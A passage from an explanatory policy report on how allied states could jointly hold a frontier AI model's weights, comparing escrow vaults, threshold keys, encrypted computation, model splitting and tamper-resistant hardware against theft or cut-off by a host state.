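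Members would need a way to check what was in the deposit, because an encrypted file looks like noise whether it contains the current model, last year's model or nothing. The usual method is to compare hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters a single digit of the file. If the deposited weights and the running weights have the same hash, they are the same. But the host's own machines would calculate the hash of the running weights, and the host could make them report a false one. To prevent this, foreign inspectors would have to be present, or the chips would have to produce a signed statement that the host couldn't forge.

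The agent could also test the deposited model's behaviour by loading it onto an isolated machine in front of all the members, giving it questions the host hadn't seen, and comparing its answers with those from the live service. With the randomness switched off, the same weights should give almost the same answers. The members would then immediately encrypt the tested copy. The test would show that the deposit matched the model the partners use, but the host might still have a better one it had never told them about.

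Besides the weights, the deposit has to include the architecture, the software that runs the model, the safety filters and some instructions. Engineers from another member should probably test it by setting up the model from the deposit alone. Otherwise the first country to need the deposit might find that a file is missing.

The members would have to update the deposit often. If developers retrain their models as often as Moonshot does, a yearly deposit could be several versions behind. The members could require a new deposit before every deployment. Storage would cost little, but each deposit would take a witnessed ceremony. IANA requires the root key's operator to be able to hold a ceremony at 30 days' notice, which would be slow for a model release and very slow for an emergency, such as a hospital losing its model. The members would also need to delete old deposits, since last year's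 model may still be worth stealing.

### Who decides on a release

Some triggers are easy to recognise, such as soldiers at the data centre or a host's formal withdrawal from the treaty. Members may disagree about others. For example, if the host blocks a member's requests for two weeks and calls it maintenance or a safety measure, someone has to decide whether that counts as a cut-off.

An automatic trigger could avoid the argument by having the vault release the weights unless the host sends a signed message every week. But a broken cable or a cyberattack could then release a frontier model, and nobody could take it back. Bostrom's kill switch also responds to a missing message, but it only stops some machines, which the members can start again.

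The members could vote on whether to release the weights, but the six-of-nine rule works badly for a small country in a dispute with the rest. If New Zealand loses access because most of the founders want it cut off, it will not find five others to open the vault. It would do better with an independent tribunal that could order a release within days. The order would only work if the tribunal had key shares of its own or the key holders obeyed it.

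This creates another risk, because the model is only as secure as the copy that is easiest to open. Suppose the tribunal and two members could open the escrow copy, while opening the main copy required six founders. A state that wanted the model would ignore the main copy and put pressure on the tribunal.

A milder remedy would be for the vault's operator to run the model at a neutral site and answer the wronged member's requests, so that no single member gets the weights. This seems better to me than handing over the weights, but the site would need its own chips, kept ready and mostly idle.

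### Whose law applies to the vault

The host's police could seize a vault on its territory, so at least one copy should be kept in another country. That country could seize its copy too. If the copy were encrypted, the country couldn't read it, but it could still stop the agent from releasing it when a member needed it. Keeping copies in several countries makes this less likely and costs little.

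It also matters who runs the vault. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can require a provider under US jurisdiction to hand over data it controls, even if the servers are abroad. A vault in Switzerland might therefore offer less protection from the US government if an American cloud company runs it. A court could also order a person or company to surrender a key share.

Estonia has tried a legal solution to part of this problem, called a "data embassy". Under a 2017 agreement with Luxembourg, it keeps copies of important state databases in a data centre there, in rooms that Luxembourg's officials may not enter without Estonia's consent. An AI project could negotiate similar protection for its vaults, with the immunity belonging to the joint organisation rather than to one country.

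Luxembourg has little reason to want Estonia's land register, though, whereas many states would want a frontier model. A government prepared to break a treaty over the model could also break into the data embassy. The immunity would mostly protect members' access to the copy in ordinary disputes, and they would have to rely on encryption to keep the weights secret in serious ones.

### A copy without chips

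A member that received the weights would still have to run them. A single machine might be enough for one copy, but a country that had moved its tax office and hospitals onto the model would need many. It would also need electricity, engineers who knew the system, and staff on call at night to fix it. If the country had to order the chips after the cut-off, the host might well control their export.

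Escrow is therefore worth most to members that already have a data centre they could switch over. The international fuel bank in Kazakhstan has a similar limit, since its uranium is useful only to a state with reactors. Even a well-prepared member would receive a model that stopped improving on the day it was released from escrow, unless the member could train it further by itself. The model might be enough to keep hospitals running while the member negotiated or moved to another supplier, but it wouldn't keep the member at the frontier.

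### When the model is running

The lock protects weights only while they are in storage. Ordinary inference uses the unencrypted weights, so somebody has to decrypt them and load them into the machines. A public service runs continuously, often with many copies of the model, and the decrypted weights stay in the machines' memory the whole time. Six founders might approve a deployment once, and the host would then have the decrypted weights in its building for months.

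A threshold lock is therefore best suited to models that nobody is using: backups, escrow deposits, retired versions, and new models that the members haven't yet agreed to deploy. To protect a model in daily use, the members would have to split the computation among themselves so that no member held all the weights, or run the model on chips that hid the weights from the chips' owner.

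## Can a model be trained and run without any member holding all of it?

A model can be trained and run this way, but every known method is either very slow or gives fairly weak protection. Two cryptographic methods let computers do arithmetic on numbers they can't read, but both are still far too slow for a frontier model. Model splitting, which gives each member a different part of the weights, is nearly as fast as ordinary computing. But a large member state could afford to retrain the parts it lacks.

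All three could also protect the weights during training, which a divided key can't do. If the members divide the model before the first training step, the complete file never exists in one place.

### Arithmetic on shares

Secure multi-party computation extends secret sharing from storing numbers to calculating with them. Suppose Canada and Japan hold a model with a single weight, 5, and a user sends the input 3. The two countries work modulo 17, as before, and hold each number as two random-looking shares that add up to it:

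| | Canada | Japan | Total modulo 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 9 | 13 | 5 |
| Input | 14 | 6 | 3 |
| Sum | 6 | 2 | 8 |

To add the weight and the input, each country adds its share of the weight to its share of the input and sends nothing to the other. The two results, 6 and 2, add up to 8, and neither country has learned the weight.

Models mostly multiply, which is harder, because Canada would need Japan's shares as well as its own. Xue, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing*, describe the usual solution. It needs three more secret numbers, prepared in advance and also held as shares: two random numbers, *a* and *b*, and their product *c*. Say that *a* is 4 and *b* is 10, so *c* is 40, or 6 modulo 17. The countries then tell each other just enough to work out two differences:

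- the weight minus *a*, which is 1;
- the input minus *b*, which is −7, or 10 modulo 17.

Neither country knows *a* or *b*, so the differences give away nothing about the weight or the input. The product of the two is

*c* + (1 × *b*) + (10 × *a*) + (1 × 10) = 6 + 10 + 40 + 10 = 66, which is 15 modulo 17.

Each country can calculate its share of that sum alone, because it only needs to multiply its shares of *a*, *b* and *c* by numbers that both countries know. However, each multiplication uses up a fresh set of secret numbers and requires the countries to exchange messages, though they can handle a whole layer of multiplications in one exchange.

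### Arithmetic on encrypted numbers

With homomorphic encryption, a single machine does the whole calculation on encrypted numbers. In a toy version, the members choose 101 as their secret key and encrypt each number by adding a random multiple of 101. The weight 5 might become 5 + 707 = 712, and the input 3 might become 3 + 404 = 407. The host, which doesn't know the key, adds the encrypted numbers and gets 1,119. The members divide this by 101 and keep the remainder, 8. If the host multiplies the encrypted numbers instead, it gets 289,784, which leaves a remainder of 15.

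This version is easy to break. Anyone who learns that 712 stands for 5 can subtract 5 to get 707 and find its factors, 7 and 101. Real schemes also add a small random error to each encrypted number. The errors grow with every multiplication, so the machine has to stop regularly and run a slow procedure to shrink them. When Yu, Soto and colleagues (2026) ran a language model this way in *Cachemir*, the procedure took more than half of the time on their graphics chip.

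For joint custody, the members would encrypt the weights and divide the key among themselves, as they would for a stored file. The host could run the model but not read its weights, and the members would decrypt only the answers. They would have to limit the length of what they decrypt, because a dishonest host could pass off part of the encrypted weights as an answer.

### How slow it is

*Scaling Shared Model Governance via Model Splitting* (Martic, Leike and colleagues, 2018) cites overheads per multiplication of more than 24 times for multi-party computation and more than 1,000 times for homomorphic encryption. It concludes that neither method could train a large network.

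Both have improved a great deal since. In December 2025, *CryptoTensors* (2025) gave a time of several minutes for one fully encrypted run of a model with about 100 million weights. By November 2026, *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) could run BERT-Base, a text model of about that size, in 25 seconds on one Nvidia A100 chip and in 5 seconds on eight newer H100s.

Chatbots use much larger models and have to run them again for every token they write. Yu and colleagues needed 1.61 minutes per token to run Meta's 8-billion-weight Llama-3-8B on one A100. Without encryption, the same chip would write dozens of tokens per second, so encryption makes it thousands of times slower. In *ROSETTA*, Yu, Ding and colleagues (2026) report a method that is 1.5 to 2.1 times as fast, but it would still take around a minute per token.

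The model also has to process the user's question before it can generate an answer. Themis, an open-source system built by Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), took 366 seconds to process 128 tokens on one H100. You et al. cut this to 94.5 seconds, or 25.3 seconds with eight chips.

Multi-party computation needs less arithmetic but far more communication. According to *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of security methods, the first system to run a model with 7 billion weights took about five minutes per token with three parties. Newer systems are much quicker once they have the secret numbers they need, such as one-time keys. *FuseFSS* (2026) reports 3.0 seconds for 128 tokens on BERT-large, which has about 340 million weights, but each run used up 37 gigabytes of keys. For a Llama model with 7 billion weights, Xue and colleagues give a figure of 256 gigabytes per query, which would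 take over three minutes to send through a 10-gigabit-per-second connection.

These systems are safe only if every party follows the procedure. A host that wanted the weights might alter its shares or reuse old keys to see what leaked. Xue and colleagues estimate that a conventional defence against such cheating would increase the one-time material for BERT-Base from 17.1 to 37.6 gigabytes per query. Adding parties slows these systems down. In *Federated Inference* (2026), a small test network took 72 milliseconds with two parties and 158 with four, without any network delay. A project with nine founders would need more than four parties.

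Most published timings for homomorphic encryption are also for an easier task, which is protecting the user's question from the company that runs the model while the company keeps its weights in readable form. Fan and colleagues state that they do not protect the weights. Joint custody would require encrypting the weights as well, so the host would have to multiply encrypted numbers together. *General Linear-Layer Algorithms for Privacy-Preserving Transformer Inference* (2026) identifies this operation as especially compute-intensive.

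Kimi K3, a frontier model, has 350 times as many weights as Llama-3-8B. If the time per token grew in proportion, it would rise from 1.61 minutes to more than nine hours. Many large models reduce computation by using only some of their weights for each token, but a host that can't read the numbers can't tell which weights to skip unless the members let it find out. More chips would help, but in You and colleagues' test, Llama ran only 3.7 times as fast on eight chips as on one.

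Training looks even less feasible. Abecassis and colleagues project a $6.6 billion training run for 2028. At the low figure from 2018, 24 times the usual cost, that run would cost about $158 billion.

### Splitting the layers

Martic and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, proposed model splitting as a cheaper alternative. A neural network consists of layers, each of which takes a list of numbers from the layer before it, combines them with its own weights, and passes a new list on. Suppose Canada holds the first layer and Japan holds the rest. One training step then works like this:

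1. Canada runs a training example through the first layer.
2. Canada sends the resulting numbers, called activations, to Japan.
3. Japan runs them through the other layers, compares the output with the correct answer, and works backwards to find how each of its weights should change.
4. Japan sends back gradients, which are numbers that tell Canada how its output should have differed.
5. Canada uses them to adjust the first layer.

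Neither country sees the other's weights, and neither can train or run the model alone. The arithmetic is the same as usual, so the only extra work is sending the numbers back and forth. Each country can also count how often the model runs, since it has to take part every time. But the activations aren't encrypted, so Japan might be able to work out from them what a Canadian ministry had asked.

### The price of a missing part

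If Japan wanted the whole model, it could put random numbers in place of Canada's layer and train the network until it worked again. Martic and colleagues measure the protection by how much this costs:

hardness = training steps needed to repair the model / training steps originally needed to reach the same performance

The score is based on the cheapest way to retrain the missing part. A score of zero means that replacing the part is free, and a score of one means that it costs as much as training the whole model from scratch. The score applies to a thief who has all the training data and the rest of the model.

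They tested this on two networks that classify photographs, AlexNet and ResNet50, and on programs that learn to play video games. In each test they trained the network, reset one layer or block of layers, and retrained it. Their appendix gives the following median costs, taking the cheaper method wherever they tried more than one:

| Network | Missing part | Full performance | 80% of the original improvement |
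|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Any one of seven layers | 39–44% | 8–22% |
| ResNet50 | One layer or block | 34–36% | 1–8% |
| A3C, a game player | First layer | 66% | 57% |
| A3C | Largest layer | 33% | 20% |
| Rainbow, a game player, without its stored experience | Any one of the first three layers | 70–71% | 59–66% |
| Rainbow, with its stored experience | Any one of the first three layers | 39–52% | 26–35% |

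A full repair often took around 40 per cent as much training as the original model, but a thief who would accept a somewhat worse model could get one with much less. A rough repair of ResNet50 took especially little training. Like modern language models, ResNet50 has "skip connections", which carry numbers past a layer as well as through it, so no single layer is indispensable.

The size of the missing part had surprisingly little effect on how hard it was to replace. A3C's first layer holds 0.6 per cent of its weights and its largest layer holds 93 per cent, yet the first was twice as hard to replace. Members therefore couldn't use the number of weights they held to judge how well they were protected. The game-playing models were generally harder to repair because a damaged one plays badly and produces poor examples to learn from. Repair became much easier when Rainbow kept its memory of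 earlier games, so members would have to guard such records along with the weights.

All of these figures are upper bounds on security, because Martic and colleagues tried at most four ways of retraining each network and a thief might find a more efficient one. They point out that a thief might also have old activations, and in a joint project it certainly would. During training, Japan receives the output of Canada's layer for every example. If it also has the examples, it can train a new layer to produce those outputs from them. That should be much easier than repairing the network without knowing what the missing layer did.

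### Parts that stop fitting together

A thief might also collect the parts one at a time. This worries people who want to train large models on volunteers' computers over the internet, where anyone can leave, rejoin under another name and receive a different part. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) describes a method meant to prevent this by continually changing the parts in ways that cancel out.

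A simple model might have two parts, one that multiplies its input by 6 and another that multiplies the result by 5, so the whole model multiplies by 30. The holders pick a random number, say 2, then multiply the first weight by it and divide the second by it. The weights are now 12 and 2.5, and the model still multiplies by 30. Later they repeat this with 5, which gives 60 and 0.5. A thief who copied the first part between the two changes and the second part after both would have weights of 12 and 0.5, and a model that multiplies by 6 instead of 30.

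In a real model, the weights form tables of numbers (matrices), and the random factor is an invertible matrix, meaning one that another matrix, its inverse, can undo. The computer on one side of a boundary multiplies its weights by the random matrix, the computer on the other side multiplies its own by the inverse, and both then delete the matrix. A thief who stole parts at different times would have to guess the product of all the random matrices used between the thefts.

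Long and colleagues tested this on two small language models, Qwen-2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.2-1B, which have roughly half a billion and one billion weights. After 10,000 changes at 32-bit precision, perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text, had moved by less than 0.01. Making a change every 30 seconds slowed inference by about 3 per cent and used 10 per cent more memory. Training took 1.6 per cent longer with the changes in tests on versions of GPT-2.

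They then attacked the method by assembling a Llama model from layers that didn't match. At first it did about as badly as a random network. Repairing it to a perplexity of 20 took at least 60 per cent of the training text needed to reach that level from scratch. A perplexity of 20 is a modest target, so the result doesn't show how much training a thief would need to match the original model, and a better attack could again reduce that amount. The experiments also ran on single machines that simulated a network.

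### When the attacker is a state

The method is for a network of many participants, each with at most a small fraction of the computers. A host state would have far more. Under Forethought's plan, half of the data centres would be in the United States.

Long and colleagues provide a formula that shows how much this matters. They assume that the network assigns parts at random, and that a thief can still match parts from three consecutive periods. If the thief controls a share *p* of the computers, and the model has *S* parts with *R* copies of each, the chance of getting every part within three periods is

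(1 − (1 − *p*)^(3*R*))^*S*

If a model is split into ten parts with five copies of each, a thief with 1 per cent of the computers has about a three in a billion chance of collecting every part within three reshuffling periods. Even if the network reshuffled the parts every 30 seconds for a year, the thief's chance would be only 0.3 per cent. A thief with half of the computers would have a 99.97 per cent chance within three periods, and a 73 per cent chance of holding a matching copy of every part at the start, without combining parts from different periods.

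The obvious remedy is to give each country fixed parts instead of assigning them at random. The American machines might always run the first five parts and the allies' machines the last five, so the United States would never receive the other half just by waiting. As host, it would have to steal the missing parts or retrain them.

Changing the weights does little against theft if there are only two sides. The host could save its own half when its spy copies the other, and the two would match. The method helps more when a thief needs parts from several countries and gets them months apart. Even then, a state that runs the part next to a stolen one can keep the random matrices at that boundary instead of deleting them.

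That leaves the cost of retraining as the main barrier. Long and colleagues think that even a tenth of the original training cost would be more than attackers could afford in their setting. This is plausible for volunteers but not for a state that has just paid for most of a frontier model. Sixty per cent of $6.6 billion is about $4 billion, and the host would already have the data centres. Retraining would still take time and a great many chips, which gives the partners some chance of noticing.

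Splitting a model also makes it easier to cut off access. If each of the nine founding countries holds a different part, any one of them can stop the model for everyone. To let any six run it, the project would have to place every part in at least four countries. To also keep any five from holding the whole model, it would need 126 parts, with 56 in each country. These are the same numbers as for the padlocks in the last section.

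But unlike a padlock without its key, a model without one of its parts may still work. Any five founders would lack just one of the 126 parts, and a large language model usually still works fairly well with a single layer removed. Many models have fewer than 126 layers (Llama-3-8B has 32), so their parts would have to be slices of layers, which Martic and colleagues expect to be easier to replace than whole layers.

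### The delay between continents

Keeping fixed parts of the model in different countries also makes it slower. A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on those before it. If the first half of the model is in Virginia and the second half in Germany, the activations have to cross the Atlantic for every token, and the new token has to come back before the model can begin the next one.

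A round trip between continents takes around 80 milliseconds. An answer of 1,000 tokens, or about 750 English words, therefore takes at least

1,000 × 0.08 seconds = 80 seconds

before counting any time for the arithmetic, and faster chips wouldn't help. *Beyond Latency* (2026), a comparison of the two cryptographic methods, uses 70 milliseconds for long-distance connections, which would make it 70 seconds. Long and colleagues cite about six tokens per second for Petals, a system that runs a model with 70 billion weights on volunteers' computers. At that speed, 1,000 tokens take nearly three minutes.

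A person might put up with waiting 80 seconds for an answer, but AI agents write far more text than a single answer contains. An agent that needed a million tokens for a long programming job would wait more than 22 hours for the crossings alone.

Distance slows multi-party computation much more because the parties have to exchange messages several times in each layer. With 32 layers and, say, ten exchanges per layer, one token would take 320 round trips, or about 26 seconds. An answer of 1,000 tokens would take seven hours.

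The members of a split project could reduce the delay. A small, unprotected model could predict the next few tokens, and the large model could check them all in one pass. If each pass produced four tokens on average, the 80 seconds would fall to 20. Countries close to each other could also share a model. At 10 milliseconds per round trip, which is realistic within western Europe, 1,000 tokens would need 10 seconds of travel. Handling many users at once would keep the machines busy, but it wouldn't shorten any user's wait.

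Delay matters less in training, because a single step can process millions of tokens together. The members would mainly need a high-bandwidth connection. If the model passes 8,192 two-byte numbers across the border for every token and trains on 30 trillion tokens in 100 days, the connection would have to carry roughly 460 gigabits per second in each direction. That is expensive but well within the capacity of a modern undersea cable.

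The project could avoid nearly all of the delay by putting every part of the model in the same building, with a locked room for each country's machines. The host country's police could then open the rooms and take the other members' parts, unless the chips kept the weights hidden.

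## Can secure hardware protect the weights from the state that hosts the data centre?

Today's chips can't reliably protect the weights from the host state. They can hide a running model from the data centre's software and from staff who log in remotely, which usually slows the model slightly. But chip makers don't promise protection against someone who can take the machine apart, as a host state can. Researchers have proposed sealed chips that would erase their secrets if anyone opened them, but for frontier AI these are still only designs.

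### Giving the key to a machine

Confidential computing protects data while a machine is using it. The processor sets aside a protected area and encrypts its memory with a key that the operator's software never has. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes how Intel provides this area on the central processor and Nvidia extends it to the AI chips, encrypting the traffic between them.

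The members of a joint project could then give their key to a machine instead of a person. Suppose that an encrypted model is stored in Virginia and that it takes six of the nine founders' key shares to open it. They would go through these steps:

1. The host starts a machine, and the hardware calculates a hash of the software it has loaded.
2. The chip signs a statement containing the hash, which is called an attestation.
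3. The founders check the signature against the manufacturer's certificates and compare the hash with that of the program they have approved.
4. If everything matches, six founders send their key shares, encrypted so that only the protected area can read them.
5. The machine combines the shares, decrypts the weights inside the protected area and starts answering requests.

If the host added a line to the program to copy the weights to a disk, the hash would change and the founders would refuse to send their shares of the key. A divided key alone would not give this protection. But the hash only identifies the program, so the members still have to read the code and check that it has no flaw that would let the weights out, and do so again for every update.

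The Future of Life Institute's *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023) describes a small working example that the think tank built with Mithril Security, a start-up. A "custodian" leases a model to a "borrower", who runs it on the borrower's own machines but can't read the weights. The custodian receives trustworthy figures on how much computing the borrower does, and has an off-switch that the borrower can't remove. The institute warned that the demonstration was not necessarily deployable, because it used Intel's central processors, which are slow for AI, and because some hardware attacks still needed countermeasures.

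The institute imagined the United States leasing models to its allies in this way. In a joint project hosted by the United States, the members together would be the custodian and the host would be the borrower. Using the off-switch would also have to require several members' consent. Otherwise, whoever held it could cut off everyone else.

### What it costs in speed

Confidential computing is far faster than multi-party computation or homomorphic encryption because the chip does arithmetic on unencrypted numbers. Most of its overhead comes from encrypting data and commands as they travel between chips.

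Asad and Grunseid, who work for the vendor Confidential.ai, ran the same tasks on one machine with the protection on and off. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) made a similar comparison on an older Nvidia chip.

| Test | Chips | Cost of the protection |
|---|---|---|
| Running a model with 229 billion weights, tuned software | Four B200s | 1.5% fewer tokens per second |
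| The same model | Eight B200s | About 3% fewer |
| Running a small model, unmodified software | One B200 | 34–39% fewer |
| Training | Eight B200s | Each step takes about 10–13% longer |
| Running models with 7 and 30 billion weights | One H100 | 15% and 17% fewer |

Wang and colleagues report that the unprotected chip produced 17.7 and 21.1 per cent more tokens than the protected one. They advise operators to reserve 15 to 25 per cent extra capacity at first and then test their own workloads.

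The large losses with unmodified software come mostly from waiting. Each command to a protected chip takes about 12 microseconds longer than usual because it goes through an encrypted channel. In one test, the program vLLM sent about 185 commands for every step in which it wrote a token for each of eight users:

185 × 12 microseconds = 2.2 milliseconds

An unprotected step took 4.5 milliseconds, so the delay made each step about 50 per cent longer. Bundling the commands removes most of this delay. The loss was also smaller for longer answers. On eight chips, it fell from 14 per cent for answers of 256 tokens to about 1 per cent for answers of 2,048. *EnclaveX* (2026) found that the slowdown on Nvidia's H200 was high for short inputs and few users but shrank as the inputs got longer and the number of users grew. The attestation software added no slowdown.

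The cost of this protection in frontier training is harder to estimate. Asad and Grunseid used only one machine, whereas frontier training runs use thousands of chips across many machines. The protection also blocks the direct route between the network and an AI chip's memory, so data has to pass through the central processors. If the added cost stayed at 10 to 13 per cent, it would come to $660 million to $860 million for the $6.6 billion training run that Abecassis and colleagues project for 2028. The actual figure could well be higher, though still far below the cost of training with multi-party computation.

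### Why the host is the hardest adversary

Confidential computing suits a company that rents machines from a cloud provider and doesn't want the provider to read its data. The provider doesn't want to be caught spying on customers, and its guards keep strangers away from the servers. In a joint project, the guards work for the host state, which is the party the other members are worried about.

The host state would need to defeat the hardware's protections only once to get the weights. It controls the building, so a government laboratory could study a server for months, where a burglar might have only a few minutes. A host may also have legal power over the chip maker, and Nvidia, AMD and Intel are all American companies. Attestation relies on the maker's certificates, so an altered chip would pass the partners' checks if the US government forced the maker to certify it as genuine.

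Researchers with physical access to the machines have already defeated protections on commercial chips from Nvidia, AMD and Intel, according to Georgia Tech's *New Physical Attacks are Quickly Diluting Secure Enclave Defenses*. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments* (2025) says the company does not plan any countermeasures, because physical attacks are outside the scope of its product. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the company still considers such attacks out of scope. Petrie and Aarne's *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) notes that Nvidia didn't claim its protections could withstand sophisticated physical tampering either. This is a defensible choice for companies whose customers mostly fear hackers and dishonest administrators, but it leaves out the main threat to joint custody, which is physical tampering by the host state.

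Attestation also doesn't show where a machine is, only what software it is running. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports on research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, who found that an attacker could make a user check a genuine machine but send data to a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the check to the connection, and none prevented the attack. Members of a joint project would therefore want their own inspectors to record which machines are in the building, and would need a better protocol before sending any key shares.

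### Sealing the chip

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes hardware that could withstand tampering even by a state. The report is the overview to a three-part study commissioned by ARIA, a British research funding agency. Each AI chip, or small group of chips, would go inside a sealed enclosure with a second, simpler chip called a guarantee processor.

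In the full design, everything that enters or leaves the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor. The processor can encrypt the weights before they leave, so that only other approved devices can read them, and it can block computations that break the agreed rules. Its design would be public, so that every member could look for hidden weaknesses. Publishing the design is more realistic for a small chip like this than for a whole AI chip, which contains the maker's trade secrets.

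The enclosure might have fine wires running through its walls. Cutting or drilling through the wires would change their electrical properties, and the device would then erase its secret keys. It could also destroy the AI chip, for example by applying too high a voltage. A battery would keep the sensors working when the power was off.

A cheaper enclosure would reveal tampering but not prevent it, like a seal on a medicine bottle. Petrie and Aarne consider this sufficient for checking whether a state has obeyed a treaty, because a state that wants to cheat in secret would be afraid of leaving traces. It would be much weaker protection for joint custody, because the partners might find the broken seal a week after the host had copied the weights, and a host that had decided to seize the model openly wouldn't care about being detected.

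AI chips are hard to seal against tampering. An Nvidia B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so the enclosure has to let air or liquid through without leaving an opening for tools. The chips also break down. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 chips, the run stopped 466 times in 54 days, and hardware problems caused 78 per cent of the unexpected stops. If technicians are allowed to open the enclosure for repairs, the host could disguise tampering as a repair. Otherwise, each failure inside means losing a chip or relying on spares.

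It is also unclear how strong the enclosure would be. In 2025 only four devices on sale had the highest rating under FIPS 140, the American standard for cryptographic hardware. Petrie and Aarne knew of no publicly reported break of any of them, but thought states could probably defeat the best existing enclosures. A state could assign thousands of experts to the problem. If it had helped design the enclosure, it could also have left a subtle weakness in it.

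### Rules that need several signatures

The guarantee processor would follow rules written in its firmware, the basic software built into a device. For a shared model, these rules might allow the devices to answer every member's requests but forbid them from retraining the model or sending the weights to an unapproved machine. The members would sometimes need to change the rules, and the host must not be able to do so alone.

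*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) suggests that a small group of "approvers", each a major state or group of states, sign every update. The factory would put their public keys into each device, which would reject any update that lacked even one of their signatures, so every approver would have a veto. Smaller states could act together as one approver.

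An approver with a veto could also block a necessary change, such as a fix for a security flaw. And a data centre could ignore a new rule. To prevent this, each set of rules would expire, perhaps after three months, and a device that had not received a new set would lock itself.

If the rules expire, a single approver can stop the model by refusing to renew them. Suppose that the approvers are the United States, a European group and an East Asian group, and that the United States refuses to sign anything else until it gets permission to retrain the model for its armed forces. If the rules run out, every device stops, including those that serve hospitals. Aarne and Petrie would therefore let some fraction of the approvers, such as a majority, extend the old rules unchanged. The European and East Asian groups could then keep the model running.

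It is hard to choose how many of the three approvers should have to agree to an extension. If one could grant it alone, that approver might agree to a strict new rule in public and secretly extend the old one for its own machines. Devices could attest to which version of the rules they are using, which would expose some of this cheating, but a state might claim that the missing devices had been lost in transit. If an extension required two approvers, any two could refuse it until the third gave in to their demands.

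Updates could also pass by a large majority, with no formal vetoes. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on having enough votes to block a change, because the others could otherwise write rules that slowed one country's chips in particular.

A fallback ruleset would lower the stakes of a dispute. When the normal rules expired, the devices would switch to a restricted mode that nobody could revoke, instead of shutting down. The study's examples of permitted uses include small computations and running models that the authorities have already approved as safe. In a joint project, the fallback could let all members keep using the current model but not retrain it or start a new one. A dispute would slow development without cutting anyone off. But if someone found a security flaw in the fallback, the members could not force an unwilling host to install the repair. Aarne and Petrie also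 consider a fallback very difficult to build into early versions.

### One processor from each bloc

Rivals might not trust any single guarantee processor, however public its design. Aarne and Petrie suggest putting two in each device, one designed and built by each bloc. Both would run the same checks, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. A hidden weakness in the American processor would then be of little use unless the Chinese one had it too. Countries outside both blocs could also trust the device, as long as they did not expect the two blocs to collude.

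The extra processor might raise the cost of the security measures from 5 to 10 per cent of the cost of the chip. Each bloc could also stop the other's machines by building its processor to give a different result at a chosen moment. A third processor would let any two outvote the other, but the blocs would have to agree on who builds it.

Two processors would still need an enclosure that both sides trusted, because the part that compares their outputs has to be housed somewhere. One bloc's enclosure could go inside the other's, or each bloc could build the enclosures for the chips that the other uses. The second option seems well suited to a host, because its partners would build the enclosures for its chips and would have a strong incentive to make them secure. The host would still have to check that the enclosures contained no hidden off-switch.

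### Testing one device in a thousand

A good design doesn't help if somebody alters the devices in the factory. Aarne and Petrie propose that inspectors from each bloc watch production, and that a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in 1,000, be thoroughly tested. Some of these would be imaged in detail to compare the chip with its design.

If inspectors test a share *p* of all devices, each altered device has a chance of 1 − *p* of escaping. The chance of catching at least one of *n* altered devices is therefore

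1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

(Aarne and Petrie give the same formula but mislabel it as the chance that the sample contains none.) For one test per 1,000 devices, assuming that the test always recognises an altered device, the results are:

| Altered devices | Chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 8 | 0.8% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% |

Sampling thus works well against a state that needs thousands of altered chips, for example to train a forbidden model in secret. It does little against theft, because, as Aarne and Petrie note, extracting a powerful model may take only one compromised device. Even if a thief had to alter all eight chips in a machine large enough to hold the model, inspectors would miss them more than 99 per cent of the time. To have an even chance of catching a single altered device, inspectors would need to test half of all production, and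 the most thorough tests destroy the chip.

Aarne and Petrie would also assign devices to customers at random, so that a state could not direct altered devices to its own data centre. This helps less when one customer is very large. If half of the data centres were in the United States, as Forethought proposes, a single altered device would have roughly an even chance of ending up there.

Checks after delivery might do more to stop a host. Aarne and Petrie suggest a register of devices, surprise inspections, cameras installed by a trusted party, and logs of when each device was switched off. The owner would have to explain any gaps.

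### What exists today

Data centres can already buy AI chips with confidential computing and attestation. In early 2025, Nvidia's version protected a single AI chip, and by mid-2026 Asad and Grunseid could test it on eight linked chips. Tamper-resistant hardware is also on sale, but mostly for smaller jobs, such as protecting cryptographic keys. On 12 November 2026, AMD announced versions of its Versal AI Edge chips designed to protect sensitive information against sophisticated physical attacks, according to TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*. This range is for embedded systems, such as those in vehicles and aircraft, not for the data centres that run frontier models.

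The complete package, with a guarantee processor, a sealed enclosure and jointly signed rules, remains a proposal. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) lists older chips and large-scale attestation among the problems governments would still have to solve.

Petrie and Aarne estimated that an outside team could develop a first version for $10 million to $100 million. Even the higher figure is about 1.5 per cent of the projected cost of one frontier training run in 2028. Time is the bigger obstacle. Deployment might take two to four years if the parts fitted existing machines. Building them into new AI chips and waiting for those to replace the old ones would take about four to eight years from when the manufacturer started work. The first version's enclosure would also be only tamper-evident. It could show the partners that the host had opened a machine, but it could not stop the host from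 taking the weights.

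## What would equal access require, and could one state still cut it off?

Equal access would require every member to get the same version of the model on the same day, under the same restrictions, with the same right to adapt it and enough computing time to use it. Members can promise all of that in a treaty, but a state that hosts the machines, or has legal power over the company that runs them, could still cut the others off. In June 2026 the United States ordered Anthropic to bar all foreigners from its two newest models, and the company disabled both for everyone.

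### Terms that a treaty could state

Members will argue about what "equal" means unless the treaty defines it. It might promise four things:

- Every member gets each new version on the day that anyone outside the development team first uses it.
- The same safeguards and permitted uses apply to every member, including the host's army and intelligence services.
- Every member may fine-tune the model, meaning train it further on its own data, on the same conditions.
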